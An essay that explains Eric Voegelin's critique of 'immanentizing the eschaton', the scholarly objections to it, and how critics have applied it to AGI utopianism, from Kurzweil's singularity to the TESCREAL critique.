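# Eric Voegelin's "immanentizing the eschaton" as a critique of AGI utopianism

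## What Voegelin argued in 1952

To "immanentize the eschaton" is to try to achieve within history, by human action, the fulfilment that Christians hope for beyond it. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin accused modern mass movements of doing this, from liberal progressivism to communism and National Socialism. Critics now make the same accusation against AGI utopianism, the expectation that artificial general intelligence will permanently end humanity's worst evils, such as death and want.

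Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person or human institution. Voegelin, writing at the start of the Cold War, had neither in mind. He took his vocabulary from theology. In Christian thought, the eschaton is the end and fulfilment of history, which God brings about. "Transcendent" describes what lies beyond the world of ordinary experience, and "immanent" describes what lies within it. To "immanentize" a hope is to move its object from beyond the world into it. Voegelin wrote of the "fallacious immanentization of the Christian eschaton"; the slogan came later, through the journalist William F. Buckley.

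Voegelin (1901–85) came from Cologne and studied and taught in Vienna. In 1938, after German troops entered Austria, he and his wife fled to the United States, according to the short biography in VoegelinView's *Gnosticism*, a selection from his writings. His 1952 book grew out of six lectures he gave at the University of Chicago in 1951. Their official subject was how political societies claim to represent a truth higher than themselves. The argument about the eschaton is in the last three lectures, which deal with the modern age.

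### From Augustine to Joachim

Early Christians expected Christ to return soon and establish the Kingdom of God. When he did not return, the Church gradually moved the hope of perfection out of history. Chapter 20 of the Book of Revelation conflicted with this change because it promises that Christ will reign with his saints on this earth for a thousand years. If the Church took this literally, its only role would be to wait for that reign. According to Voegelin, Augustine, a bishop and theologian who wrote in the last decades of the western Roman Empire, dismissed the literal belief as "ridiculous fables" and declared that the thousand years were the present age of the Church, which would last until the Last Judgment.

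Augustine then separated profane history from sacred history. In profane history, empires rise and fall while the world grows old and people wait for its end. Only sacred history has a direction. It culminates in Christ and the founding of the Church, and it belongs to a larger story that ends in eternal rest with God. So no emperor or reform can bring salvation any closer, however much good they do.

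This view prevailed through the Middle Ages, but it suited a declining empire better than a growing civilization. By the twelfth century, towns were expanding, new religious orders had spread, and people found it hard to believe that they lived in the world's old age. Joachim of Flora (1135–1202), a Calabrian monk, offered another view by applying the Trinity to history. The age of the Father had been the age of the layman, the age of the Son was the age of the priest, and the age of the Spirit would be the age of the monk, bringing the perfect spiritual life. Joachim compared the ages to calculate their length and concluded that the age of the Son would end in 1260.

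Voegelin finds four symbols in this scheme and follows each of them into modern politics.

| Symbol | In Joachim | Later forms, according to Voegelin |
|---|---|---|
| Three ages, the third of them final | Father, Son and Spirit | Ancient, medieval and modern history; Comte's theological, metaphysical and scientific phases; Marx's primitive communism, class society and final communism |
| The leader | A figure who will appear by 1260 and open the third age | Machiavelli's prince; the supermen of Condorcet, Comte and Marx; the dictators of the twentieth century |
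| The prophet | Joachim himself, who knows the plan of history | The intellectual who knows where history is going |
| The brotherhood that needs no institutions | An order of monks who receive grace without a church or sacraments | The Puritan churches of the saints; part of the democratic creed; Marx's withering away of the state |

Some of these pairings are much closer than others. Marx's sequence has the same structure as Joachim's, including the final stage in which compulsion disappears. The division into ancient, medieval and modern has little in common with Joachim's sequence except that it has three parts, and a historian can use it without supposing that the modern age is the last. Voegelin's account of Joachim is also uncertain. P2P Foundation's *Eric Voegelin on Gnosticism as the Source of Modernity* points out that Voegelin relied on secondary literature for Joachim and departs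 from the original sources; scholars began most of the editing of Joachim's main writings only after Voegelin's death.

Joachim expected his third age to come through a new descent of the Spirit, which no human effort could replace. Later thinkers gradually dropped the descent between humanism and the Enlightenment. The eighteenth-century idea of progress gave history a goal that it would reach by its own momentum. Voegelin's examples already included the hope of ending death through human progress. In a passage that Teologia Polityczna publishes in Polish, he remarks that the superman of Condorcet, the French philosopher of progress, even has the prospect of eternal life on earth.

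People kept different parts of the Christian picture, which combines a movement (the pilgrim's progress) with the state of perfection it aims at (the vision of God). Progressivists such as Diderot kept the movement but left the goal vague, wanting more of whatever was already good. Utopians kept the perfect state but were vague about the means. Thomas More, who gave utopia its name, understood why his was impossible, and Voegelin thought less of the later idealists who proposed to abolish war, or fear and want. Marx kept both the movement and the goal, expecting a revolution to transform human nature and so bring about the perfect state. Voegelin expected humanistic liberals to be indignant at his view that these three positions lie on a continuum, along which moderates move toward radicalism because they share the radicals' premise.

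### The fallacy

All this is a history of ideas, and a belief can have strange ancestors and still be true. The argument that the belief is unfounded occupies roughly a paragraph of the book. It turns on the Greek word *eidos*, meaning form or essence. For Plato and Aristotle a city has an eidos, a nature that a philosopher can come to know. Voegelin denies that history as a whole has one. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

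1. The course of history as a whole is not an object of experience, because it extends into an unknown future.
2. Therefore history as a whole has no form that anyone can know.
3. Therefore a person who claims to know the final state of history is treating a symbol of faith as if it were a statement about a thing in the world.

Accepting the first step of Voegelin's argument doesn't require religious belief. Neither does accepting the second, if it is read as a claim about what we can know. Voegelin writes that "history has no eidos" (essential form), but an unknown future shows only that we cannot know history's eidos, if it has one. This weaker claim is enough for his purpose.

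Step 3 contains two separate claims. The first, that nobody is entitled to say what the final state of history will be, follows from step 2. The second is that whoever says so has borrowed a Christian symbol. This is a claim about where a belief came from, so a critic has to show it case by case, with evidence about what people read and whom they copied. An atheist might accept it in any given case. Voegelin plainly also holds that the symbol had a proper use in the first place, because there is a transcendent reality to which faith responds. Only this further claim requires religious belief. A reader who rejects it can still use steps 1 and 2 against Marx, but will think that Augustine had no better grounds for his own hope.

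Voegelin's argument applies only to claims about the meaning or the end of history as a whole. It gives no reason to doubt a forecast that a vaccine will eliminate a disease, because the forecast concerns one stretch of history and rests on causes that other people can examine. The forecast may still be badly wrong for other reasons. The argument would apply if the forecaster added that the resulting condition would be final and that nothing afterwards could undo it.

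### Certainty and its price

Voegelin thought the fallacy was so elementary that he had to ask why able people commit it. He did not think stupidity or dishonesty could explain seven centuries of European thought, so he looked at what the thinkers gained, which was certainty about the meaning of history and their own place in it. Christian faith does not offer that certainty. "Uncertainty is the very essence of Christianity," Voegelin writes, since the believer has no proof of things unseen except faith itself. He argued that many people cannot bear this for long, and that as Christianity and literacy spread, more of them understood how uncertain their faith was. They could not return to the old gods, in whom belief had died, so they turned to gnosis.

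*Gnosis* is Greek for knowledge. "Ancient gnosticism" is a modern label for various religious groups of the first centuries AD, many of which, scholars have thought, sought escape from the material world. Voegelin uses "gnosticism" more broadly, for the belief that people with the right knowledge can free the world of its evils by their own action. He holds that this modern attitude descends from the ancient one, a claim scholars have disputed ever since. He concedes that ancient gnosis does not by its own logic lead to theories of history, and explains the connection by the self-confidence of an expanding medieval society.

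Gnostics in this sense may proceed by thinking, as Hegel did, or by feeling the divine within themselves, as sect leaders do. They may also act, and Voegelin's examples are Auguste Comte, Marx and Hitler. The part of the book closest to the present debate about AI concerns people who expect salvation from science. Comte, the French founder of positivism, wanted to replace the era of Christ with his own, and Voegelin counted scientism, the faith in science as a way of salvation, among the strongest gnostic movements of his day. He mentions "salvation through physics, economics, sociology, biology, and psychology".

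Voegelin's psychological explanation is thin. He infers that people wanted certainty from the fact that their beliefs provided it, and he says almost nothing about what Comte or Marx felt. A wish for certainty also doesn't make a belief false. His proposal works better as an explanation of why the mistake attracts people, once other arguments have shown that it is a mistake.

Voegelin grants that the mistake has been productive. People who believe that their work in this world will save them devote to it all the energy that earlier generations devoted to caring for their souls. He calls the resulting growth of science and technology, health, education and social responsibility stupendous. He uses this to answer the old question of how a civilization can advance and decline at the same time. It advances because people now look to progress for salvation, but it also declines because they neglect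 the life of the spirit, which he considers the source of order in people and societies. He sees the end point as totalitarianism, in which a sect of activists takes over the whole civilization and rules it in the name of the sect's truth. Here the argument does depend on religious or at least Platonic premises, since someone who thinks that courts, habits and shared interests keep a society in order has no reason to expect the decline.

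### The dream world

In his last lecture, Voegelin argues that false ideas about the end of history ruin political judgment. He says two principles govern existence: whatever comes into being will also pass away, and no human mind can grasp the process from beginning to end. People who await a final realm deny both. They expect a society that will begin and never end, and they think they understand the process because they know its goal. Voegelin calls the resulting picture of reality the dream world, and its believers misjudge dangers because they misjudge causes.

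The dreamers do notice dangers and stay energetic, and Voegelin distinguishes them from the comfortable citizens of a tired society who would rather not look. But they respond with gestures, including moral condemnation, declarations of intention, resolutions, appeals to the opinion of mankind and the outlawing of war. Voegelin calls these "magic operations". In a later conversation that VoegelinView reprints, he explains magic as the attempt to reach an end that the structure of reality makes unattainable, such as jumping out of a window in order to fly. When a policy has bad effects, the dreamers do not revise their idea of cause and effect. They reason that they meant well, so the fault must lie with "some other person or society that does not behave as it should".

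Voegelin's main example is the 1930s, when Western governments deplored the rise of National Socialism but did nothing while a small effort might still have stopped it. He sees the same dream in how the Western powers handled the peace, since they had let the Soviet army advance to the Elbe, disarmed Germany and Japan, and sent their own soldiers home. He adds that the diagnosis fully fits only the progressives and idealists of the Western democracies, and fits the rulers of totalitarian empires less well.

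A secular reader can use this part of the critique most easily, by checking whether a group that announces a danger then acts on it, and whom it blames when things go wrong. Voegelin's own use of the test is uneven. The 1930s support him, but the disarmament of Germany and Japan does not obviously do so. West Germany and Japan became prosperous allies of the United States, which would be surprising if the policy had been made in a dream, as he held. A declaration of intention can be empty or can lead to a treaty, and he gives no rule for telling a magic gesture from a sensible first move that happened to fail.

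### *A Glimpse of Sion's Glory*

Voegelin's most detailed case comes from England just before the civil war. He introduces it with the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker's portrait of the Puritan. In Hooker's account, a man with a "cause" denounces the conduct of the upper classes until his listeners believe he has rare integrity. He blames every evil on the government, then offers a new form of government as the remedy. His followers come to think of themselves as the elect, keep to each other's company and have a reply ready for any objection. If a critic shows they are talking nonsense, they answer that people also thought Christ's apostle mad.

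The pamphlet *A Glimpse of Sion's Glory* appeared in 1641, and the edition Voegelin used attributes it to the preacher Hanserd Knollys. It again draws on chapter 20 of Revelation, where an angel, acting alone, throws Satan into a bottomless pit for a thousand years. The pamphlet says that Babylon, the city of evil, will fall at any moment and that human beings should help bring it down. It blesses anyone who "hath any hand in pulling down Babylon", even those who dash its children against the stones. It says God has chosen the common people for this work because the noble and the rich, and above all the bishops, are in the grip of Antichrist.

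*A Glimpse of Sion's Glory* then describes the coming kingdom. Kings will bow down and lick the dust from the feet of the saints, who will wear white linen. Laws may become unnecessary, because Christ will be present in person. People who now have little will have plenty, and they will have it on earth: "Not only heaven shall be your kingdom, but this world bodily." For Voegelin this has nothing to do with Christianity, because the saint no longer leaves the transfiguration of the world to God's grace beyond history, but takes over the angel's task here and now.

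The pamphlet does not fully fit Voegelin's reading. Its author says that God will do the decisive work and that human effort will only assist. Voegelin reports this but dismisses it with a joke that the God who comes "skipping over mountains" is really the Marxist dialectic of history, which skips over thesis and antithesis until it sets believers down in communism. The joke does not answer the point. By the standard Voegelin applied to Joachim, a writer who waits for God to intervene has not fully immanentized the eschaton. The pamphlet is better evidence for a halfway stage, in which believers still rely on God but have begun to act on his behalf.

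The example does show a pattern that recurs in later movements. Voegelin observes that people who promise a transformed world rarely describe it beyond listing the present evils it will lack. They promise abundance, very little work and no government compulsion. Marx and Engels even defended their lack of detail, arguing that nobody has experienced life with a transformed human nature.

When a programme does exist, it can be alarming. In 1649 a group of Fifth Monarchy men, radical Puritans who expected Christ's rule on earth, addressed a set of *Queries* to Lord Fairfax, the commander of the army. They wrote that God would give the saints authority over the nations, and asked how the kingdom could belong to the saints while the ungodly voted and held office. Voegelin argues that the new world was supposed to succeed the old one, but the old one does not disappear when expected, so the two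 become armed camps. He anticipates the objection that he judges Puritanism by its extreme wing, and replies that the moderates have compromised with reality, so only the radicals show the nature of the movement. This rule is risky because it makes any movement with some fanatics look fanatical at its core.

### The six features

Voegelin later reduced the diagnosis to a checklist. It stands in the essay "Ersatz Religion", in *Science, Politics and Gnosticism* (1968), and One Eternal Day's *Political heresy* (2023) quotes it at length. The gnostic, in Voegelin's sense:

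1. is dissatisfied with his situation;
2. puts this down to the poor organization of the world, and not to human inadequacy, his own included;
3. believes that salvation from the evil of the world is possible;
4. believes that the order of being must change in the course of history, so that a good world develops out of a wretched one;
5. believes that human beings can bring this change about by their own effort;
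6. looks for the formula that will do it, and comes forward as a prophet to proclaim it.

Voegelin applied the list to progressivism, positivism, Marxism, psychoanalysis, communism, fascism and National Socialism, according to Bucknell University's *Summary of Voegelin's "Ersatz Religion"*. Much of the list would fit many other people too. Voegelin admits that nearly everyone is dissatisfied with something, and Christians also believe in salvation from evil, though they expect it through grace in death, while the world stays as it is. Gnostics differ in believing that human beings can remake the order of being within history, and in claiming to know how.

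Voegelin asserts, without much argument, that the world has a given structure that people have no power to change. A planner who thinks otherwise must first picture the world without its awkward features, and in the essay Voegelin finds such omissions in More, Hobbes and Hegel. His argument therefore depends on what counts as structure. If death does, a programme to abolish it is hopeless from the start, but if death is a fact about bodies that medicine might alter, the programme is a matter for biologists, who may well conclude on biological grounds that it will fail. Voegelin gives no rule for deciding which evils are part of the structure and which can be removed. Smallpox, for example, had killed people for many centuries and was still killing them in 1952, but a vaccination campaign had ended it by 1980.

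## How the thesis became a slogan, and what scholars objected to

*Time* magazine ran a feature on *The New Science of Politics* in 1953, and American conservatives took up the book's attack on modern ideology. One of them, William F. Buckley, who founded the magazine *National Review* in 1955, turned Voegelin's "immanentization of the Christian eschaton" into the slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" Members of Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth organization, wore it on buttons in the 1960s and 1970s.

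The slogan "Don't immanentize the eschaton" makes it sound as if reformers could bring about the end of history and should choose not to, because a command not to do something usually implies that it can be done. Voegelin thought nobody could bring it about. This wording therefore makes ambition the offence, whereas Voegelin objected to a claim to knowledge.

The slogan also leaves out Augustine's distinction between sacred and profane history, so someone who hears only the slogan cannot tell an eschaton from a large improvement. Public Discourse (2025) traces the original phrase to this distinction. Voegelin charged that modern thinkers, especially since Hegel, had merged the two kinds of history.

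The buttons were conservative, but Voegelin was wary of parties on both the left and the right, as Eugene Webb notes in *Voegelin's "Gnosticism" Reconsidered*. One of the few political figures he admired without reservation was John R. Commons, a Wisconsin economist who wanted a minimum wage, stronger unions and some redistribution of wealth. The slogan has also been reversed. *‘Immanentizing the Eschaton’* (Dyzenhaus 2025), a history hostile to Voegelin, cites a 2012 essay on Christian politics by Joshua Hawley, later a Republican senator, with the subtitle "Immanentize the Eschaton!"

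### What Voegelin changed

In 1971 the University of Notre Dame held a conference to mark twenty years since the Chicago lectures. The historian Stephen McKnight taped Voegelin's closing address and quotes it in VoegelinView's *Gnosticism and Modernity* (2005). Voegelin said he had nothing to retract but a lot to add. He complained that people asked him every day whether the Russian government was gnostic. Gnosis, he said, was only one element in the "modern compound", alongside apocalyptic traditions and Neoplatonism, a late ancient philosophy descended from Plato.

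Voegelin retracted nothing, but he added a great deal to his account. Marsilio Ficino and other scholars revived Neoplatonism in fifteenth-century Florence and again described the cosmos as full of divine forces. "All modern immanentist speculation originates here," Voegelin now said, although in 1952 he had started the story with Joachim, some three centuries earlier. McKnight adds detail from the Hermetic writings, ancient texts attributed to the sage Hermes and translated by Ficino. In their creation myth, the first human being falls in love with nature and enters it willingly. The few who gain full knowledge become gods on earth, able to master nature and perfect society. Ancient gnostic knowledge offered release from the world, so the Hermetic promise of power over it is a much better match for people who expect salvation from science.

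Voegelin repeated the point in a 1976 letter, when an editor asked whether magic, alchemy and the rest might count as kinds of gnosticism. He advised against classifying them that way. Webb reports that at a 1978 conference at Vanderbilt University, Voegelin said he would probably not use the term if he were starting again.

Voegelin never gave up the thesis, though. In memoirs he dictated in 1973, he said he had had to revise his position, but that the category's application to modern ideology "of course, stands". *Gnosis in Eric Voegelin's Philosophy* follows the theme into his last book, *In Search of Order*, where the ancient gnostic wants to escape from the world into the beyond, while the modern one wants to force the order of the beyond into the world. By this account, both are revolting against the human condition as it is, despite their opposite aims.

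Another revision matters more for Voegelin's argument that nobody can know the form of history as a whole. In 1952 he had sketched a "giant cycle" of civilization that rose to its height with the appearance of Christ and had been descending through modern gnosticism ever since. This sketch gave history such a form. By *The Ecumenic Age* (1974) he had found that his material did not fit a single course, and he dropped the idea that history follows one. The later work is therefore more consistent with his argument than the book in which he first made it.

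### The missing ancestors

Voegelin based his understanding of ancient gnosticism mainly on the work of the philosopher Hans Jonas, who published a study of it in 1934. According to Jonas, the gnostics believed that lowly powers made the world and guard it as a prison, and that the true God is alien to it. They also believed that human beings carry a trapped divine element, which special revealed knowledge can set free.

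Webb compares this picture with Voegelin's six features. The first three, from dissatisfaction to the hope of salvation, all fit. The fourth, a change in the order of being within history, begins to introduce Voegelin's own system. The last two, human effort and the formula for it, are the opposite of what Jonas described, since his gnostics despaired of this world and looked for salvation elsewhere. Because each item follows smoothly from the one before, a reader can miss the shift from Jonas's account to Voegelin's.

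Webb quotes Voegelin attributing the project of perfecting the world by human action to "all gnostic movements", which weakens any defense that he was describing only a modern variety. Jonas told Webb in 1987 that Voegelin had not understood his conception. Jonas found the gnostics of his own century among existentialists and nihilists, who feel like strangers in the universe, not among people with plans for improving it.

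The claimed line of descent is no better supported. In 1952 Voegelin asserted that gnosis had survived from antiquity into Joachim's time, but said his lecture left no room to show how. Webb concludes that Voegelin had no concrete evidence and simply expected that some existed. Voegelin had high hopes for the Coptic manuscripts found at Nag Hammadi in Egypt in 1945. Most readers had no access to them until an English edition appeared in 1977, and the manuscripts did not support his claim.

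In *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996), which Webb summarizes, Michael Williams proposed dropping the term. He found no surviving text in which a so-called gnostic writer calls himself one. The category goes back to Irenaeus, a bishop who catalogued heresies around AD 180 and grouped people together because he thought they were wrong. In some of the Nag Hammadi texts the maker of the world is evil from the start, but in others he is good or becomes good. Some are hostile to the body and others praise it. If Williams is right, Voegelin's gnostics reverse a religion that may never have existed as a single thing.

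Joachim also fits poorly as an ancestor. In *Modernita ako imanentizácia eschatónu*, Riedl (2013) compared the four symbols Voegelin found in Joachim with Joachim's surviving writings, including some still unpublished. Joachim's leader is a reforming pope. The society of the third age has a strict hierarchy with monks at the top, so it is hardly a brotherhood without institutions. The age itself is worldly and will end in tribulation, so it is not final. Joachim also condemned the Albigensians, the one sect of his day that people have identified as gnostic, for teaching that the spirit must flee the body.

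Riedl still thinks Voegelin was right to see a turning point in Joachim, but he offers a better explanation. Augustine had taught that the good and the wicked would remain mixed together in the Church until the Last Judgment. Church reformers from the eleventh century onward wanted to separate them within history, and Joachim asked what the world would look like if they succeeded. On this account, the hope for a purified society had a respectable origin inside the Church. Riedl calls gnosticism and immanentization opposites, because the gnostic sees God as wholly absent from the world, while the reformer sees him as increasingly present in it.

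These findings do not affect the central argument, since none of its steps depends on the history of sects. They do discredit the claimed descent from ancient Gnosticism, which was most of the reason for using the name. Calling an opponent "gnostic" now adds little beyond the scorn Irenaeus attached to the word.

### Keeping the pattern without the lineage

The political scientist Michael Franz tried to keep Voegelin's diagnosis while dropping the claim of historical descent. In *The Concept of Gnosticism and the Analysis of Spiritual Disorder* (VoegelinView, 2005), he argues that Voegelin was himself moving toward this position. The early Voegelin wrote as if gnosticism had reached Marx through a chain of predecessors: Marx admired Thomas Müntzer, the radical of the German Reformation, who followed Joachim, who knew gnostic writings. By 1974 Voegelin treated such cases as separate but equivalent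 events in people's minds. On this view, all human beings live with uncertainty, contingency, imperfection and death. Some accept this, while others revolt and look for knowledge that will abolish it. Those who revolt need not have read one another, and a gnostic book will move only a reader already in revolt.

This revision answers Webb's complaint about missing evidence. Franz accepts that it also means giving up the claim that gnosticism is the essence of modernity, since the same revolt could occur in any century. But the argument now depends entirely on a person's state of mind, where Voegelin's case was weakest to begin with. Two people may work equally hard to defeat a disease, one out of revolt against mortality and the other because her father died of it. Franz answers that a critic has to show the revolt by patient study of what the person wrote, and he warns against polemicists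 who skip that work. The revision is reasonable with this condition, but the condition rules out most uses of the slogan.

### Did progress come from Christianity?

Voegelin's third step was in part to claim that anyone who announces the final state of history has borrowed a Christian symbol. The philosopher Karl Löwith had made a similar claim in *Meaning in History* (1949), calling modern progress "secularized eschatology". Styfhals's *No Spiritual Investment in the World* (2019) sets out Löwith's reasoning. According to Löwith, the Greeks thought that everything recurs, as sunrise and sunset do, and would have found a philosophy of history a contradiction in terms. Jews and Christians thought of time as a line running from creation to redemption. Believers in progress kept the line and its hopeful direction but left out God. Löwith's evidence is mostly that the belief in progress resembles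 the Jewish and Christian view and that the Greeks had nothing similar.

Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966) that resemblance does not prove inheritance. In Christian belief the end breaks into history from outside, while progress comes from causes already at work within it. He traced the idea of progress to more modest beginnings, when astronomers had learned that their science needed observations from many generations and writers had begun to argue that moderns could equal the ancients. Christianity did leave behind the question of what history as a whole is for. When the Christian answer lost its authority, people kept asking the question, and believers in progress stretched their limited idea until it seemed to answer it. The historian Thomas Moynihan has since applied this argument to beliefs about AI.

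Styfhals reports that Blumenberg also argued that the early Church had to settle down in the world and establish institutions because the expected end did not come. In his view, eschatology had therefore become worldly long before the modern age, and modern thinkers had no pure eschatology left to secularize.

If Blumenberg is right, Voegelin cannot accuse modern thinkers of stealing their ideas from religion, but he can still accuse some of them of overreaching. The question they inherited is about history as a whole, and the first two steps of Voegelin's argument explain why nobody has the evidence to answer it. Neither man's argument counts against the modest idea of progress, but both count against predicting that improvement leads to a permanent final condition, wherever that idea came from.

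### Godless religions and a Christian objection

Hans Kelsen, the jurist who helped write Austria's 1920 constitution, had supervised Voegelin's doctoral thesis in Vienna. He wrote a long reply to *The New Science of Politics* in the mid-1950s and later expanded it into *Secular Religion*. According to Dyzenhaus, he withdrew that book when it was in proof and had to repay the press a large sum. Both versions came out only after his death.

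Kelsen objected to the phrase "secular religion" because religion involves belief in a god or some other power beyond the world. He argued that a doctrine denying any such power is not a religion, however much it resembles one, and that the label lets a critic dismiss an argument as a creed without answering it. Voegelin's title "Ersatz Religion" is open to this objection, but the objection doesn't refute his argument about knowledge, because a claim to know the end of history is unfounded whether or not we call it religious.

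Kelsen's stronger objection is a counterexample, Thomas Hobbes. Voegelin counted him among the immanentizers, but Kelsen read him as expressly rejecting a final stage of humanity. Hobbes wanted a state in which people who disagree about salvation could live in peace, and he expected it to be fragile. A secular political theory can therefore do without an eschaton, and Voegelin's continuum from moderate liberals to revolutionaries has a gap. The political theorist Judith Shklar made a related complaint in 1957, classing Voegelin as an extreme case among writers who saw only a war between Christianity and totalitarianism, with no secular alternative.

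Dyzenhaus also charges that Voegelin's 1936 book on Austria defended its authoritarian regime and that his later attack on liberalism continued the same project. Voegelin's admirers dispute this. The charge bears on how far to trust his account of liberalism, but it doesn't affect whether his argument about the end of history is sound.

Some of the difficulties come from Christian doctrine. In Voegelin's vocabulary, fulfilment lies beyond history, but Christians also believe that it has already entered history, in the birth and resurrection of Christ. Löwith wrote that what begins with Christ is "the beginning of an end", and the theologian Rudolf Bultmann held that for the believer the age of salvation has already begun. On this view, God himself has brought the eschaton into the world, so "immanentizing" it cannot be wrong as such.

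Voegelin therefore separates the two realms more sharply than the faith he was defending allows. This objection does not justify the political movements he attacked. As Styfhals explains, Löwith followed Augustine in holding that the kingdom of God is not a future political order and that salvation concerns each individual soul. A Christian could restate Voegelin's charge against these movements as one of presumption, because they claim to finish by human effort what God has begun, or to know when it will be complete.

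Voegelin later came closer to this objection. In *The Ecumenic Age* he wrote that the appearance of Christ had made the expectation of the end a force in history, "both in forming and deforming humanity". Franz recalls that this dismayed many Christian readers, who had taken the earlier book as a call to defend Christianity against an outside enemy.

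## AI belief described as a religion, from the singularity to TESCREAL

In the 1990s critics began to describe some engineers' hopes for AI as a religion, most of them without drawing on Voegelin. They were responding to a handful of popular books. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a living brain layer by layer and simulates each layer on a computer until the whole mind has moved there, a process now called uploading. Moravec thought a person was a pattern and not a body, so the copy would be the same person and could keep backups.

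In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil made uploading part of a history of the universe in six epochs. In the first four, information is stored in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its machines, and in the sixth, this merged intelligence spreads outward until the universe "wakes up". The fifth epoch begins with the singularity, a supposed point at which self-accelerating machine intelligence changes the world in unpredictable ways, which Kurzweil dates to 2045.

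Kurzweil comes about as close as any modern author to claiming what Voegelin said nobody could have, knowledge of the form of history as a whole. He argues that each stage of evolution produces tools that speed up the next, and he plots decades of falling computing costs as evidence. That trend supports a forecast about computing, and perhaps about what people will do with it, but it gives very little support to a claim about the destiny of all matter.

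### From the monastery to the laboratory

David Noble, a historian of technology, argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers had carried Christian hopes for centuries. As Tingis Magazine summarizes the book, early Christian elites had looked down on manual work as a distraction from the search for grace. Benedictine monks in the early Middle Ages came to believe instead that useful work helped to restore the likeness to God that humans had lost in the Fall. Noble follows this idea through Joachim, whom Voegelin also treated as a turning point, and on to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He objects that engineers who are really after transcendence neglect what ordinary people need.

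Noble also claims that our technologies would have developed differently without this Christian outlook, which is hard to test. Printing and gunpowder came from China, so at least some important inventions did not depend on it. A Benedictine monk's reasons for working are also weak evidence of a programmer's reasons a thousand years later.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), the religion scholar Robert Geraci made a narrower comparison, between popular science books on robotics and AI, including Moravec's and Kurzweil's, and early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. He found that the writers in both groups feel alienated in the present world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect human beings to receive purified bodies so that they can live there. In the Book of Revelation, a new Jerusalem comes down from heaven, and Paul tells the Corinthians that the dead will rise imperishable. In the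 modern books, the new world is virtual, and people enter it by leaving their bodies behind.

Plenty of people dislike the world as it is and want a better one, so the first two features prove little. The third, the promise of a new body, is much more specific, but it could have arisen without borrowing from religion. People die because their bodies fail, so anyone who promises an escape from death more or less has to promise a different body. Ancient apocalyptic writers also mostly waited for God to act, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil expect engineers to do the work, a difference that matters for Voegelin's charge.

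The same comparison circulates as a joke. Many evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will carry living believers up to heaven. In Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character dismisses the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012. The joke implies that a small group expects to leave everyone else behind, and that its members are waiting for rescue instead of fixing things. The first implication fits uploading reasonably well, but the second fits badly because the people it mocks were trying to build what they awaited.

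### The seven ideologies

The most influential version of the charge is political. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. They asked why so many companies were trying to build AGI and attributed it to a group of seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. The dates below follow Globaia's guide to the paper.

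| Ideology | Central idea | Beginnings |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death | The biologist Julian Huxley popularized the word in 1957; the movement dates from the late 1980s |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and vitality can expand without limit, helped by free markets | Extropy Institute, 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring about the singularity | The word dates from 1991 |
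| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and re-engineer it | Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto*, 2010 |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason and decide better | The website LessWrong, 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future matters more than almost anything else | Oxford, 2010s |

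Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' reports on who funded whom, and histories of eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of their paper, explains how they connect the seven ideologies to eugenics. First-wave eugenicists, following Francis Galton, wanted to improve the human stock by deciding who had children. A second wave appeared in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within one generation. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in this second wave and treat the other six ideologies as related to it.

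Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, is the main link to the first wave. But the organized movement began some thirty years after he popularized the word, and the shared word doesn't show what its founders took from him. The evidence about later attitudes is stronger. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a central figure in several of the seven movements, listed "dysgenic pressures" among the risks to humanity's future, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. In the 1990s he had sent the Extropian mailing list an email claiming that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologized in 2023 and repudiated the email, though Torres says he never withdrew the claim. The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a scheme for scoring people that, according to the former member Carla Cremer, deducted points for an IQ below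 120.

All this is discreditable and a fair reason to ask whose interests these movements have in mind, but it doesn't establish that AGI is a eugenic project. Someone could want AGI in order to cure diseases without holding any view about IQ, and Gebru and Torres accept that many people working on AGI don't subscribe to the ideologies behind it.

Torres makes the religious part of the charge most plainly in a 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres says that a group of atheists who missed the hope religion gives "invented a new, secular religion", with a man-made heaven in this world. In Torres's account, cryonics companies offer resurrection by freezing the dead for later revival, and AGI takes the place of God. Kelsen would have objected to the phrase "secular religion", but Torres's man-made heaven is an example of immanentization, even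 though Torres doesn't use the term. Some adherents have described their own beliefs in similar terms. In a manifesto that Torres quotes, Goertzel expects science to achieve "most of the promises of religions". That is better evidence than a stray remark such as the one *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*, by Labowe-Stoll, reports from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman said that working on frontier AI feels like being "on the side of the angels", but he may have been using a figure of speech.

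This belief has a hell as well as a heaven. In the literature Gebru and Torres examine, an AGI that shares human values could solve all our problems, and one that doesn't will by default destroy us. They call these two sides of the same coin, because the people who warn of the second outcome often still consider the first worth the risk. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on their work, adds that fear of the apocalypse has driven such people to try to build AGI before anyone else does.

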